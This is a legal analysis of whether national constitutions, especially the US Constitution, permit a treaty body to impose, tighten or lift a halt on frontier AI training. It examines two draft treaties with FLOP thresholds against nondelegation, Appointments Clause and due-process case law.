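# Constitutional limits on giving an international body binding power over frontier AI training

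## How a treaty body can bind a state, and what an AI halt would ask of it

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Many treaties also set up a treaty body, such as a council, a meeting of the parties or a technical secretariat, to take decisions once the treaty is in force. A state that gives such a body the power to take decisions binding on the state makes an international delegation. Two published proposals for controlling artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such a delegation. They would halt training (the computing-heavy process of fitting a model to data) for the most powerful AI systems and let a treaty body decide how strict the halt should be and when it should end. No such treaty is in force, so any view on whether national constitutions allow one applies existing law to draft texts.

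### What binds a state and what binds its people

Suppose a state promises by treaty that nobody on its territory will train a model above a certain size, and a company there does so anyway. The state has broken its obligation to the other parties, which may protest, demand a remedy or retaliate. Whether the company has acted unlawfully depends on the state's own law. The force that a treaty or a treaty body's decision has in a country's own courts is called its domestic effect, and a rule can fully bind the state without having any.

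Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code of treaty law, a state may not use its internal law, including its constitution, to justify breaking a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception where the state's consent manifestly violated a fundamental rule of its own law on who may conclude treaties. The United States never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary international law. A government might join an AI treaty and then find that its constitution stops it from obeying the council. It would most likely still owe the other states compliance, so there is good reason to settle the constitutional problem before ratifying.

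A state finally commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. Signature usually comes earlier and, for most important treaties, does not yet bind the state. In the United States, the President ratifies a treaty after two-thirds of the senators present have consented, although presidents also conclude many international agreements under ordinary statutes.

After that, a treaty's effect in domestic courts varies a good deal by country. Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, provisions of treaties and of decisions by international institutions become binding after publication if their content can bind everyone. In the United Kingdom, a ratified treaty gives nobody rights or duties in court until Parliament passes a statute to give it effect. Textbooks call the Dutch approach monist and the British one dualist.

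American law has elements of both. Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaties, which courts apply directly as law, from treaties that first need a statute from Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas courts as domestic law, even though the United States had an international duty to obey it. The majority relied largely on the wording of the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, and read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches.

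### How a treaty body's decisions come to bind

In the simplest arrangement, states write the rule into the treaty itself and ratify it, with no need for a treaty body. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the senators who consented to it knew that limit. Changing it would have required a new agreement. Such rules are easy to reconcile with a constitution, but they tend to become outdated.

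The Montreal Protocol (1987), which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, allows some changes to take effect faster, without a new ratification. Article 2(9) lets the parties make "adjustments" to the amounts and dates for chemicals that the Protocol already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try for consensus. If they fail, they may adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those present and voting, as long as the two-thirds includes a majority of the developing countries with special status under the Protocol and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

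In 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the end of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants. It does not stretch to new chemicals. When the parties wanted to control a further family, HFCs, they had to adopt an amendment in 2016, and the United States could not join it until the Senate consented in 2022. The senators who approved the Protocol had therefore agreed in advance to changes of quantity and timing within a known list. (Litigants in the United States have since fought over the domestic effect of other decisions by the parties.)

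Tacit acceptance, which is used heavily in maritime law, treats a state's silence as consent. For example, a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, can adopt amendments to most of the technical annex of the 1974 convention on safety of life at sea. An amendment counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that together hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It then binds every party except those that objected in time.

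The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations work similarly. Amendments bind each member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a fixed period. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the period ended, and they took effect for most other members that September. The executive branch made that decision. If it had done nothing, the country would have taken on a new obligation without a vote in Congress.

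An opt-out of this kind protects national constitutions well, since no state has to accept a rule it cannot carry out. But it suits an AI halt poorly, because a country with enough chips for frontier training could decline a tighter limit, and such countries are where the limit matters most.

The United Nations Security Council has the strongest power of this sort. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions. A decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. The Council mostly deals with particular conflicts, but in Resolution 1540 (2004) it required every state to adopt laws against non-state groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, which looks a lot like legislation. The United States and China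 can each veto such a decision, whereas almost every other member agreed on joining to be bound by decisions whose content it could not foresee.

### Two drafts for an AI halt

Both drafts come from people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, whose staff argue that building AI far beyond human ability with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, contains a full text with commentary. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law.

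Both use the same thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. They prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP (also written 1e24) and further training of older models above 10^23, and they require reporting and supervision for new runs above 10^22. Companies had already exceeded the 10^24 limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10^24 and estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year.

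The drafters also want the ceiling to be adjustable. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computation. The agreement restricts research to slow this trend, but the drafters do not count on stopping it.

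The two drafts differ most over who decides. In the November 2025 agreement, an Executive Council governs by consensus, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council appoints a Director-General to head a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates monitoring. The agreement is inconsistent about whether this body can also change the thresholds itself. Article III has it "propose" changes, while Article XIV has it make them, subject to a veto. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement follows the wording of Article XIV. If that is right, a new threshold stands unless the United States or China objects, so a government accepts it by doing nothing. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General, acting alone, can change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the Council's approval.

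A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the data centre, and either may refuse. Read literally, this rule would let a Chinese official stop an American company's training run on American soil. The technical body can also order a pause in a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Article IV does not specify whether the order goes to the state or to the company, which could matter a great deal under American law.

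Amendments to the agreement take effect when the Council's members agree, so parties outside the Council have no vote on them. The United States votes through its representative, and nothing in the text requires amendments to go back to the Senate.

The If Anyone Builds It draft spreads power more widely. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference of the Parties, in which each state has one vote, and a fifteen-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the Security Council sit on the Executive Council with ten elected states, and no member has a veto. A Technical Secretariat proposes new thresholds, and if the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to impose a lower ceiling on the United States over its objection. The Director-General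 has the same thirty-day emergency power. Exceptions for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles need the approval of two-thirds of the Council.

Amendments under this draft need the acceptance of every party, but one recommended by the Council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This is a form of tacit acceptance in which a single objection blocks the amendment for everyone, whereas a state that objects under a maritime treaty usually exempts only itself.

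The rules on leaving are nearly identical. Each treaty would last indefinitely. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition also found in arms control treaties, and must give twelve months' notice. During those months it must give up its larger clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states may still take "Protective Actions" against it, including military strikes, on credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. A state could therefore leave legally, but it could not use withdrawal to resume training.

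Both drafts contain little on domestic law. Each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" large training runs and must pass whatever statutes it needs to punish restricted research. After *Medellín*, an American court would probably read such wording as a promise that Congress has to carry out. Scher and colleagues seem to expect this, since they cite the statute Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and its amendment of the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol. In their commentary, they suggest that the government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation, to gather chips into monitored sites. They also note that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether automatic secrecy for nuclear information violates freedom of speech. The articles that create the organs and give them their powers, and the notes to those articles, do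 not address whether a national constitution would allow the organs to have those powers. Neither draft includes an article on how states would ratify it.

Governments are discussing far more modest measures than a halt, namely a dialogue between the United States and China on testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said they both favoured minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

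### The four decisions

A treaty body might decide to keep an AI halt, extend it past an expiry date, tighten it, or lift it. The drafts assign these decisions as follows.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The halt has no end date; the United States or China can veto a looser limit | The halt has no end date; it continues unless a Council majority approves a looser limit |
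| Extend | Arises only for thirty-day emergency changes; the Council decides by consensus | Arises only for thirty-day emergency changes; the Council decides by majority |
| Tighten | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto; Director-General alone for thirty days | Council majority on the Secretariat's proposal; Director-General alone for thirty days |
| Lift | Technical body, by a higher limit or an exception, subject to veto; the Council can amend the ban away by consensus | Council majority for a higher limit, two-thirds for an exception; amending the ban away needs every party |

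Keeping a halt in place is easy to overlook because it often requires no action. The body can also actively choose to keep one, for example by reviewing evidence that a class of training runs has become safe and refusing to let them resume. The company's training stays halted either way, but in the second case a foreign or international official has exercised judgment over the company.

Extension is hardly an issue under these two texts, since neither has an expiry date. Other drafters might well add one, if only to make a halt easier for legislatures to accept. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a new round of ratification. The original text had set out this option, so each legislature knew that the treaty might become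 permanent.

Tightening a halt forbids something that was lawful when the state joined. Lowering the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, for example, would forbid training runs between those two figures. This resembles an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, because a body changes a quantity within a fixed subject. But the drafts also let their technical organs redraw the boundaries of forbidden research, which is closer to adding a new chemical to the Protocol's list.

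The drafts give the least guidance on lifting restrictions. Neither draft's articles set conditions for raising the ceiling or limit how far a single change may move it, so a large enough "technical" change could end the halt in practice without an amendment. In their main text, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including a research field with a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), but they leave the details open. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let a simple majority raise the ceiling for everyone but require two-thirds to grant an exception for one medical project, which may be a drafting mistake.

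### The constitutional rules these decisions meet

In the United States, the first obstacle is the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power. It rests on Article I of the Constitution, which vests "all legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. Under a Supreme Court test dating from 1928, Congress may let others fill in the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test has been lenient, and the Court has struck down statutes for lack of such guidance only in 1935. Courts might apply it more strictly to a foreign recipient, or hold that a treaty needs a different test. Even under the lenient version, a power to lift the halt would be awkward to defend if no conditions were stated for using it.

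The major questions doctrine could add to the difficulty. It requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political weight, though the justices disagree about its basis and reach. A power to stop or restart frontier AI training would be an obvious candidate for this requirement. A conditional statute, whose prohibition begins or ends when a named event or finding occurs, might reduce both problems. Congress would write the ban itself, and the treaty body would make the finding that starts or ends it.

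The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, poses a further difficulty. It requires the President to nominate officers of the United States and the Senate to confirm them, though Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officers. The Supreme Court treats people in continuing posts who exercise significant authority under federal law as officers. Neither a Director-General chosen by a council of states nor a Chinese inspector would have been appointed this way. Whether the Clause applies to them depends partly on whether their decisions have domestic effect. Congress would keep some control either way, because under the later-in-time rule a newer federal statute prevails over an older treaty in domestic law.

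Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, expressly permits the transfer of sovereign powers. Article 24 allows the federation to pass a statute granting an international organisation public authority that the state otherwise exercises itself. Article 23 sets separate rules for the European Union. No transfer or amendment may breach Germany's constitutional identity, which consists of the principles protected by Article 79(3), including human dignity and democracy.

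## The view that lawmaking power cannot leave Congress, the President and the Senate

Some American scholars doubt that any treaty can empower a council of states to make new rules for people in the United States, and some deny it outright. The international lawyer Oona Hathaway (2008) notes that the wider school is called the "New Sovereigntists". Julian Ku, a law professor, made an early constitutional case in *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000). He wrote soon after protesters disrupted a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle, and he thought the Constitution supported their complaint more than most academics would grant.

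### From Articles I and II to the objection

Article I gives Congress the legislative power and sets the procedure for using it. A bill becomes law when both houses pass it and the President signs it, or when two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Article II provides the other way to make a binding rule, a treaty approved by a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Suppose the United States joins an AI halt treaty, and the treaty's council later votes to lower the ceiling on training compute from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23. Congress would not have passed the new ceiling if it counts as a law, nor would the Senate have consented to it if it counts as a change to the treaty. Ku's definition of an international delegation covers both possibilities because it includes any transfer of a power that the Constitution assigns to the federal government, whether treaty-making, legislative, executive or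 judicial.

Federal agencies routinely issue binding rules without a vote in Congress, but this is a weak precedent for giving that power to a council of foreign governments. As Pennington and Zorn (2023) explain in *The Controlled Substances Act*, the Supreme Court's theory is that an agency following an intelligible principle exercises executive power and merely fills in details. That may be something of a fiction, but it has some basis in Article II because the agency sits under the President. The President neither chooses nor commands the council, so its new ceiling can hardly count as the President's execution of a law. This is probably the best point in the argument, since it holds even if courts stay as lenient towards agencies as they are now.

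The text draws on an older idea that a legislature's authority is borrowed. *Whose Constitutional Authority Is It Anyway* (Wolff, 2023) quotes John Locke's argument that the people gave the legislature a power to make laws "and not to make Legislators". A defender of the treaty would answer that the senators consented to the voting procedure along with the original ceiling, so each later vote carries out a bargain they approved. A follower of Locke would reply that a legislature may not consent to a procedure for making unknown future rules. The disagreement is over how much the ratified text must settle in advance.

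### Why a recipient abroad seems worse than an agency

In a passage quoted in Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law*, Ku also raised the practical concern that international bodies are largely independent of the controls that apply to a delegation within the United States. McGinnis (2009) goes through those controls one at a time in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*.

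Voters elect the President, who appoints the heads of agencies and can dismiss most of them. Congress holds hearings and sets each agency's budget. White House staff review important regulations before agencies issue them, and courts can usually strike down a rule that exceeds the statute. These controls do not apply to an international secretariat. The President can lobby its officials but cannot fire them, and a treaty need not let an American court review their decisions. Congress can refuse to pay the American share of the costs, but this gives it much less control than setting the budget would. McGinnis adds that Americans know less about what happens in Geneva than in Washington, and that people who make careers in international bodies tend to favour expanding them.

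Congress could still repeal the statute that carries out the treaty, but McGinnis thinks this is a poor substitute for supervision. Congress can change an agency's instructions by itself, whereas changing an international scheme takes the agreement of the other states. He compares Congress to a President who cannot dismiss the head of the Environmental Protection Agency but may abolish the entire Clean Air Act. The administrator could ignore the President on almost everything, because the only punishment would be too drastic to use. The AI drafts would make withdrawal even more drastic, since a state that withdraws would also lose the use of its larger chip clusters.

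These arguments are about degree, and they apply more strongly to one draft than to the other. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues gives the United States a veto, which provides some control, but the President's representative holds it rather than Congress. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the American member can be outvoted, so McGinnis's complaints apply almost in full. He would also point out that undemocratic governments help choose the people who decide.

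### McGinnis's four models and his milder answer

McGinnis sets out four approaches the Supreme Court might take to treaty bodies whose decisions have domestic effect. He does not conclude that grants of power to these bodies are always void.

- On the *administrative law model*, either a statute or a treaty may make the grant, so long as it does so in clear words. He reads *Medellín* as a first step in this direction, because the Court refused to find domestic force in vague treaty language.
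- The *categorical constraint model* forbids all such grants. Its supporters rely mainly on the Appointments Clause and on Article III, which governs federal courts.
- The *categorical permission model* allows them all, on the theory that international officials act under international law and hold no American office.
- The *treaty model*, which he prefers, allows them only through a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

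His evidence for the last model is historical. The Articles of Confederation, which first united the thirteen states, were a kind of treaty that gave binding powers to a common body. In 1794, the Jay Treaty with Britain set up mixed commissions to make "conclusive" decisions on old debts, boundaries and captured ships. The Senate confirmed the American commissioners, but they were a minority of the debt commission. John Page, a congressman from Virginia, complained that the treaty created a court unknown to American law. Alexander Hamilton defended it by arguing that the treaty power was very broad, and that requiring the consent of two-thirds of the Senate kept it safe.

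McGinnis also argues on policy grounds that if a treaty body will be hard to control later, it makes sense to require wider agreement at the start. He estimates that the two-thirds rule is appreciably harder to meet than the requirements for ordinary legislation, but not hugely harder.

The Jay Treaty is decent evidence that a treaty can send disputes to a mixed tribunal, but weaker evidence that a treaty can create a body that makes rules. Its commissioners mostly settled claims about past events, and they could not bar a whole industry from a future activity. The Articles of Confederation are a closer precedent for rulemaking, but the thirteen states were founding a common government, which most treaties do not attempt.

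Under the treaty model, the President could not join an AI halt through an agreement approved by simple majorities in both houses. If a treaty bound the country only internationally, Congress also could not later pass a statute making all the council's future decisions binding at home, because McGinnis regards that as a way around the two-thirds rule. Congress could, however, enact a particular decision after the council had made it, since legislators would then take responsibility for its content. For example, the council could propose a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP and Congress could adopt it, but Congress would have to vote on each such decision.

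Felizardo (2016), in *The Modern Treaty-Executing Power*, would instead give a treaty body's valid decisions the same rank as federal statutes, provided they comply with the Constitution and the treaty's own rules. Under that approach, the lower ceiling would become American law without a further vote. McGinnis's treaty model could produce the same result, but only if the treaty itself had made the grant.

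### Whether a treaty body resembles a private party

McGinnis accepts that a treaty must comply with the Bill of Rights, including the guarantee that the government will not take away liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court once used that guarantee to strike down a law that gave public power to private businesses. If a treaty body resembles such a business, even approval by two-thirds of the Senate might not make the arrangement constitutional.

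The statute in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with representatives of most of the miners, set hours and wages that bound the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Its main concern was that some producers could impose rules on competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs.

Later cases narrowed the principle. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld tobacco regulations that took effect only if two-thirds of the growers in a market approved them. It upheld a similar scheme for milk the same year. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), boards of coal producers proposed prices, but a federal commission could change them. Pennington and Zorn take these decisions to mean that private parties may help with regulation as long as the government keeps control of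 it.

Volokh, in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, doubts there is a single rule against private delegation. He separates objections to what Congress may give away from objections to who may receive it. In an article at Reason, he counts at least four Supreme Court decisions that upheld grants of power to private parties, including *Currin*.

*Currin* is a problem for one of McGinnis's arguments. He says Congress may let the President act if interest rates pass a certain level, but not if the presidents of certain banks first declare that action is in the public interest, and he cites *Carter Coal*. Yet in *Currin*, the tobacco growers' votes decided whether a federal regulation took effect, and the Court allowed it. Perhaps the difference is that the growers were voting on rules for their own market. A council that votes on whether a ban written by Congress should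 apply looks more like the growers than McGinnis allows.

The Amtrak litigation shows how courts decide who counts as private. Congress had told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write performance standards jointly with a federal agency, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements. Freight railways, which own much of the track, sued. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that Amtrak was a private company and that Congress could not give it this power, even with an intelligible principle to guide it. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2015, concluding that Amtrak was part of the government based on who appointed its board, set its goals, supervised it and paid for it. In 2016 the appeals court struck the arrangement down again, this time because due process does not let a self-interested body regulate its competitors, whatever its legal form.

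A treaty body does badly on the tests by which Amtrak counted as part of the American government. Under either draft, the United States would appoint only one member of the council and would not supervise the staff. But that does not make the body private, because its members are states, which act at least nominally for the public. The 2016 ruling is therefore the more useful comparison. China's AI industry competes with America's, so an American company could argue that a rival was helping to write its rules. It helps that the same ceiling binds Chinese companies, but the coal producers in *Carter Coal* were also bound by their own code, and the Court did not think this was enough.

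Pennington and Zorn, who litigate drug cases, argue that Congress has already made an unconstitutional grant of this kind. Under a 1961 treaty, the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs can add a substance to the controlled list by simple majority, once the World Health Organization has recommended it. Section 811(d)(1) of the Controlled Substances Act then requires the Attorney General to control the drug in the United States, without the usual findings or public procedure. After the Commission listed an opioid called AH-7921 in 2015, the Drug Enforcement Administration put it in the strictest American category, citing the treaty, and unauthorised possession became a federal crime.

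This is close to what tightening an AI halt would involve. It also weakens the authors' case, because the provision has been law since 1970 and they cite no court that has struck it down. The statute also leaves the choice of domestic category to an American official, so the Commission does not write the whole rule. The restrictive view might make other long-standing laws unconstitutional. A Federalist Society article makes a similar argument against the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal crime to trade in wildlife or plants taken in breach of foreign law. Federal appeals courts have upheld that Act against such challenges.

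### The objection to New START's commission

The same worry came up in 2010, when the Senate was considering New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The treaty set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission that could agree on further measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The law professors Goldsmith and Rabkin warned that the two governments could use the commission to change American obligations without going back to the Senate.

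*Crying Fowl?* (Ford 2010) turned this into a nondelegation argument. The commission could rewrite the treaty's Protocol, which contained the rules on verification and on the commission's own powers. It could not change basic rights and obligations, but Ford doubted that this limit meant much, because the commission also helped interpret what those rights and obligations were. In his view, American and Russian diplomats would be making law together with almost no guidance from the Senate. He admitted that his knowledge of the case law was rusty, and he asked whether there was a reason to exempt treaties from the doctrine.

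Ford's remedy was for the Senate to attach instructions to its consent, and the Senate did something similar. According to Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, its resolution stated that any new limit on missile defences would need an amendment and the Senate's consent, even if the commission had agreed to it. The President also had to consult leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee before the commission met to consider additional measures.

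The commission could do nothing without American agreement. The complaint was that a President might bypass the Senate, which would also apply to the American–Chinese council in the Scher draft. Majority voting adds a separate problem, because the body could adopt a rule that the President opposed as well. New START governed weapons held by two governments, whereas an AI halt would mostly restrict private companies, which gives someone a much better reason to sue. No court ruled on the commission's powers, so the episode mainly shows what senators may demand in exchange for their votes.

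### The stricter test in *Gundy*

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General decide how sex-offender registration applied to people convicted before the law existed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, argued in dissent that the intelligible principle test had departed far from the Constitution, and that legislative power means the power to make general rules for private people's future conduct.

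Gorsuch's alternative leaves Congress three ways to share work. Congress may make the policy decisions and let someone else fill in the details, write a rule whose application depends on a fact the executive finds, or give the executive and the courts tasks that already belong to them, which can include much of foreign affairs. Justice Samuel Alito voted to uphold the law but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority wished to. But the Court kept the older test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), so Gorsuch's version is not current law.

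Under Gorsuch's version, a power to lower the training ceiling whenever a council thinks it wise would probably fail, because choosing the ceiling is the main policy decision. A formula would have a better chance. Congress could require the ceiling to fall in step with the computation needed to reach a fixed capability. At the threefold yearly fall that the drafters cite, the ceiling would drop from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. The official in charge would be measuring that computation rather than choosing a policy, although measuring progress in AI involves plenty of judgement. Gorsuch also had American officials in mind. Someone who objects to giving the power to an international body would want the President to adopt the measurement before it took effect.

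The government might also appeal to the foreign-affairs category, since an AI halt would be an agreement between countries. But domestically, the halt would mainly forbid companies from training models, which closely fits Gorsuch's description of lawmaking.

### What the view means for the four decisions

These critics should object least to *keeping* a halt that the ratified text already contains. Senators could read the ceiling on training before they voted, and Congress could write the same limit into a criminal statute. The critics have more reason to object when keeping the halt requires a new decision, such as a Chinese inspector refusing to allow an American training run. Ku's definition covers both executive and legislative power, so he would have grounds to object to the inspector's role without objecting to the ceiling.

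Extending a ban past its expiry date is harder to defend. Senators who consented to a five-year ban have not obviously consented to a sixth year, when training would be lawful if the council had not voted to extend the ban. The objection would be weaker if the original text stated what the council had to find before extending the ban and how long an extension could last. It would remain nearly as strong if the text simply let the council's members extend the ban for as long as they liked.

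The critics would object most strongly to *tightening*, because it creates a new prohibition that no American legislature chose. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, six foreign votes could be enough to impose one. The objection would also apply to the Director-General's thirty-day power, since a temporary rule is still a rule, and a company that had to stop a costly training run would have suffered most of the harm before the thirty days ended. McGinnis might accept even this power if two-thirds of the Senate had explicitly granted it, but those who favour a categorical ban on delegating lawmaking power would not.

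Lifting a halt gives companies back a freedom, which removes most of the due process complaint. The Article I complaint remains because repealing a law is also lawmaking, and senators who voted for a halt may not want a foreign majority to end it. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 offers a small precedent. Pennington and Zorn recount that the Act was to take effect only after the President certified approval by the World Trade Organization or the Security Council. President George W. Bush thought this would give legislative power to international bodies, so he treated the certification as discretionary. A President who took the same view on AI could treat a council's vote to resume training as advice, and the American ban would stay in force until someone in Washington acted.

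## The view that delegation abroad is no different from delegation at home

Other American scholars think courts should judge a grant of power to a treaty body as they judge a grant to a federal agency. The only issue under Article I would then be whether Congress gave the recipient enough guidance. Courts have almost always found that it did, so a treaty with a stated purpose and some limits should pass.

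The most direct defence of this view is *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, an unsigned 2012 note in the Harvard Law Review. It partly responded to a 2006 ruling in which a federal appeals court, citing nondelegation concerns, declined to treat a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties as American law.

### Why the recipient might not matter

The Supreme Court has let Congress tell agencies to regulate in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. According to the Harvard note, judges stopped policing such phrases because they had no consistent way to decide how much discretion was too much. Many grants to treaty bodies are narrower. If a treaty told a council to set the training ceiling no lower than necessary to prevent the development of superintelligence, the council would have more guidance than some American regulators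 have had for decades.

The note argues that the formal objection, that someone other than Congress makes the rule, applies equally when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes it. The same number, chosen under the same standard, is not obviously more "legislative" because a council chose it rather than the EPA.

Critics such as Ku would reply that the President controls the EPA. The note answers that courts have already tolerated weak presidential control over private bodies and independent agencies, whose heads the President may not dismiss at will. It adds that some treaty bodies give the President more control than he has over such agencies. The Montreal Protocol bans the pesticide methyl bromide but lets the parties grant exemptions by unanimous consent, so an American President could block any exemption. By the same reasoning, the American veto in the Scher draft would make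 its technical body fairly easy to defend.

Part of this answer is weaker now than when it was written, because it relies on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal and was the precedent at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The veto argument also doesn't apply to the If Anyone Builds It draft, under which other states can outvote the United States. The note accepts in a footnote that some treaties allow amendments without unanimous consent, and that a court might reasonably find no intelligible principle where nothing constrains that power. A council that could raise or lower the ceiling with six votes, with no stated conditions for raising it, would be close to such a case.

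The note assumes that Congress can anticipate the practical problems McGinnis raises. Legislators who expect an international secretariat to depart from their wishes can demand a veto, narrow the mandate or refuse to join. An organisation also has reason to keep its most important members content. Voters can punish the senators who gave a council power without understanding how it works. Congress may still choose badly, but the note claims that judges would choose worse. This is a reasonable argument about competence, but it will not persuade someone who thinks Article I forbids even a sensible grant.

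Negotiators may also have no workable alternative to delegation. The Montreal parties could not agree in advance on how to phase out methyl bromide, so they agreed on a ban and left the exemptions for later. The drafters of the AI agreement have a similar problem, because nobody knows which ceiling will be right after training methods have improved for several years.

### Delegation as a use of sovereignty

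In *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, Hathaway (2008) defends delegation on different grounds. Her argument concerns self-government more than the nondelegation doctrine, but it answers part of the sovereigntist case. A state agrees to each delegation and, under most treaties, can later take the power back. She therefore thinks delegating is often better described as an exercise of sovereignty than a loss of it, much as a person uses their freedom when they sign a contract.

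She admits that "the state" did not agree as a single person. The House of Representatives has no vote on a treaty, which is unusual among democracies, so a President and Senate might use a treaty to get around the House. She proposes concluding more agreements with the approval of simple majorities in both houses. McGinnis's treaty model would rule this out for a council whose decisions have domestic effect. So two people could agree that an AI council is constitutional in principle and still disagree about whether Congress had validly created it.

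Her other worry is that one government binds its successors. She thinks a withdrawal clause mostly solves this, even if leaving has drawbacks. The AI drafts fit her argument poorly. A country that leaves the World Trade Organization can set its own tariffs again, but leaving either AI treaty does not restore its freedom to train.

Guzman and Landsidle (2008) argue in *The Myth of International Delegation* that concern about international delegation is exaggerated, because meaningful delegations of sovereignty are "extremely rare" and states limit them carefully. They may well be right about existing institutions. But if such delegations are rare, there are also few precedents for a council that could forbid an entire line of private research.

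The law professor Edward Swaine took a position between the two camps in 2004. He thought international delegation differs from ordinary lawmaking because no single country controls the body and the commitments last. But he saw some constitutional value in those same features. Federalism divides power so that the national government cannot hold all of it, and an international body can provide a similar check. An AI council might, for example, stop a President from quietly exempting a favoured company. However, the Constitution names the institutions meant to check the President, and a council of foreign governments is not one of them.

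### What the treaty power and foreign affairs add

Supporters of a treaty can also point to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld both. A treaty can therefore support federal legislation that Congress might have lacked the power to pass without one.

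*Holland* is of limited help on nondelegation, which concerns who may use federal power, because the case was about the division of power between Washington and the states. Congress probably does not need a treaty to regulate frontier training, since the companies buy chips and sell services across the country. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court did not overrule *Holland*, although three justices wanted to narrow the treaty power.

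In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress may leave the President more discretion in foreign affairs than at home. Congress had authorised the President to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Prosecutors charged an American company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The Court upheld the statute, although it had struck down two domestic delegations of power the year before.

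A halt agreed with China would plainly involve foreign affairs. But in *Curtiss-Wright*, Congress had given the power to the President, and the Court was lenient because the President has his own constitutional role in foreign affairs, which a foreign-led council lacks. The law in that case also covered weapons bound for a foreign war, whereas an AI halt would forbid companies from running computers in Virginia or Texas. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as giving the President unbounded power abroad, so *Curtiss-Wright* is probably best used to support a statute that gives the President some discretion over a halt.

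### The test after *Consumers' Research*

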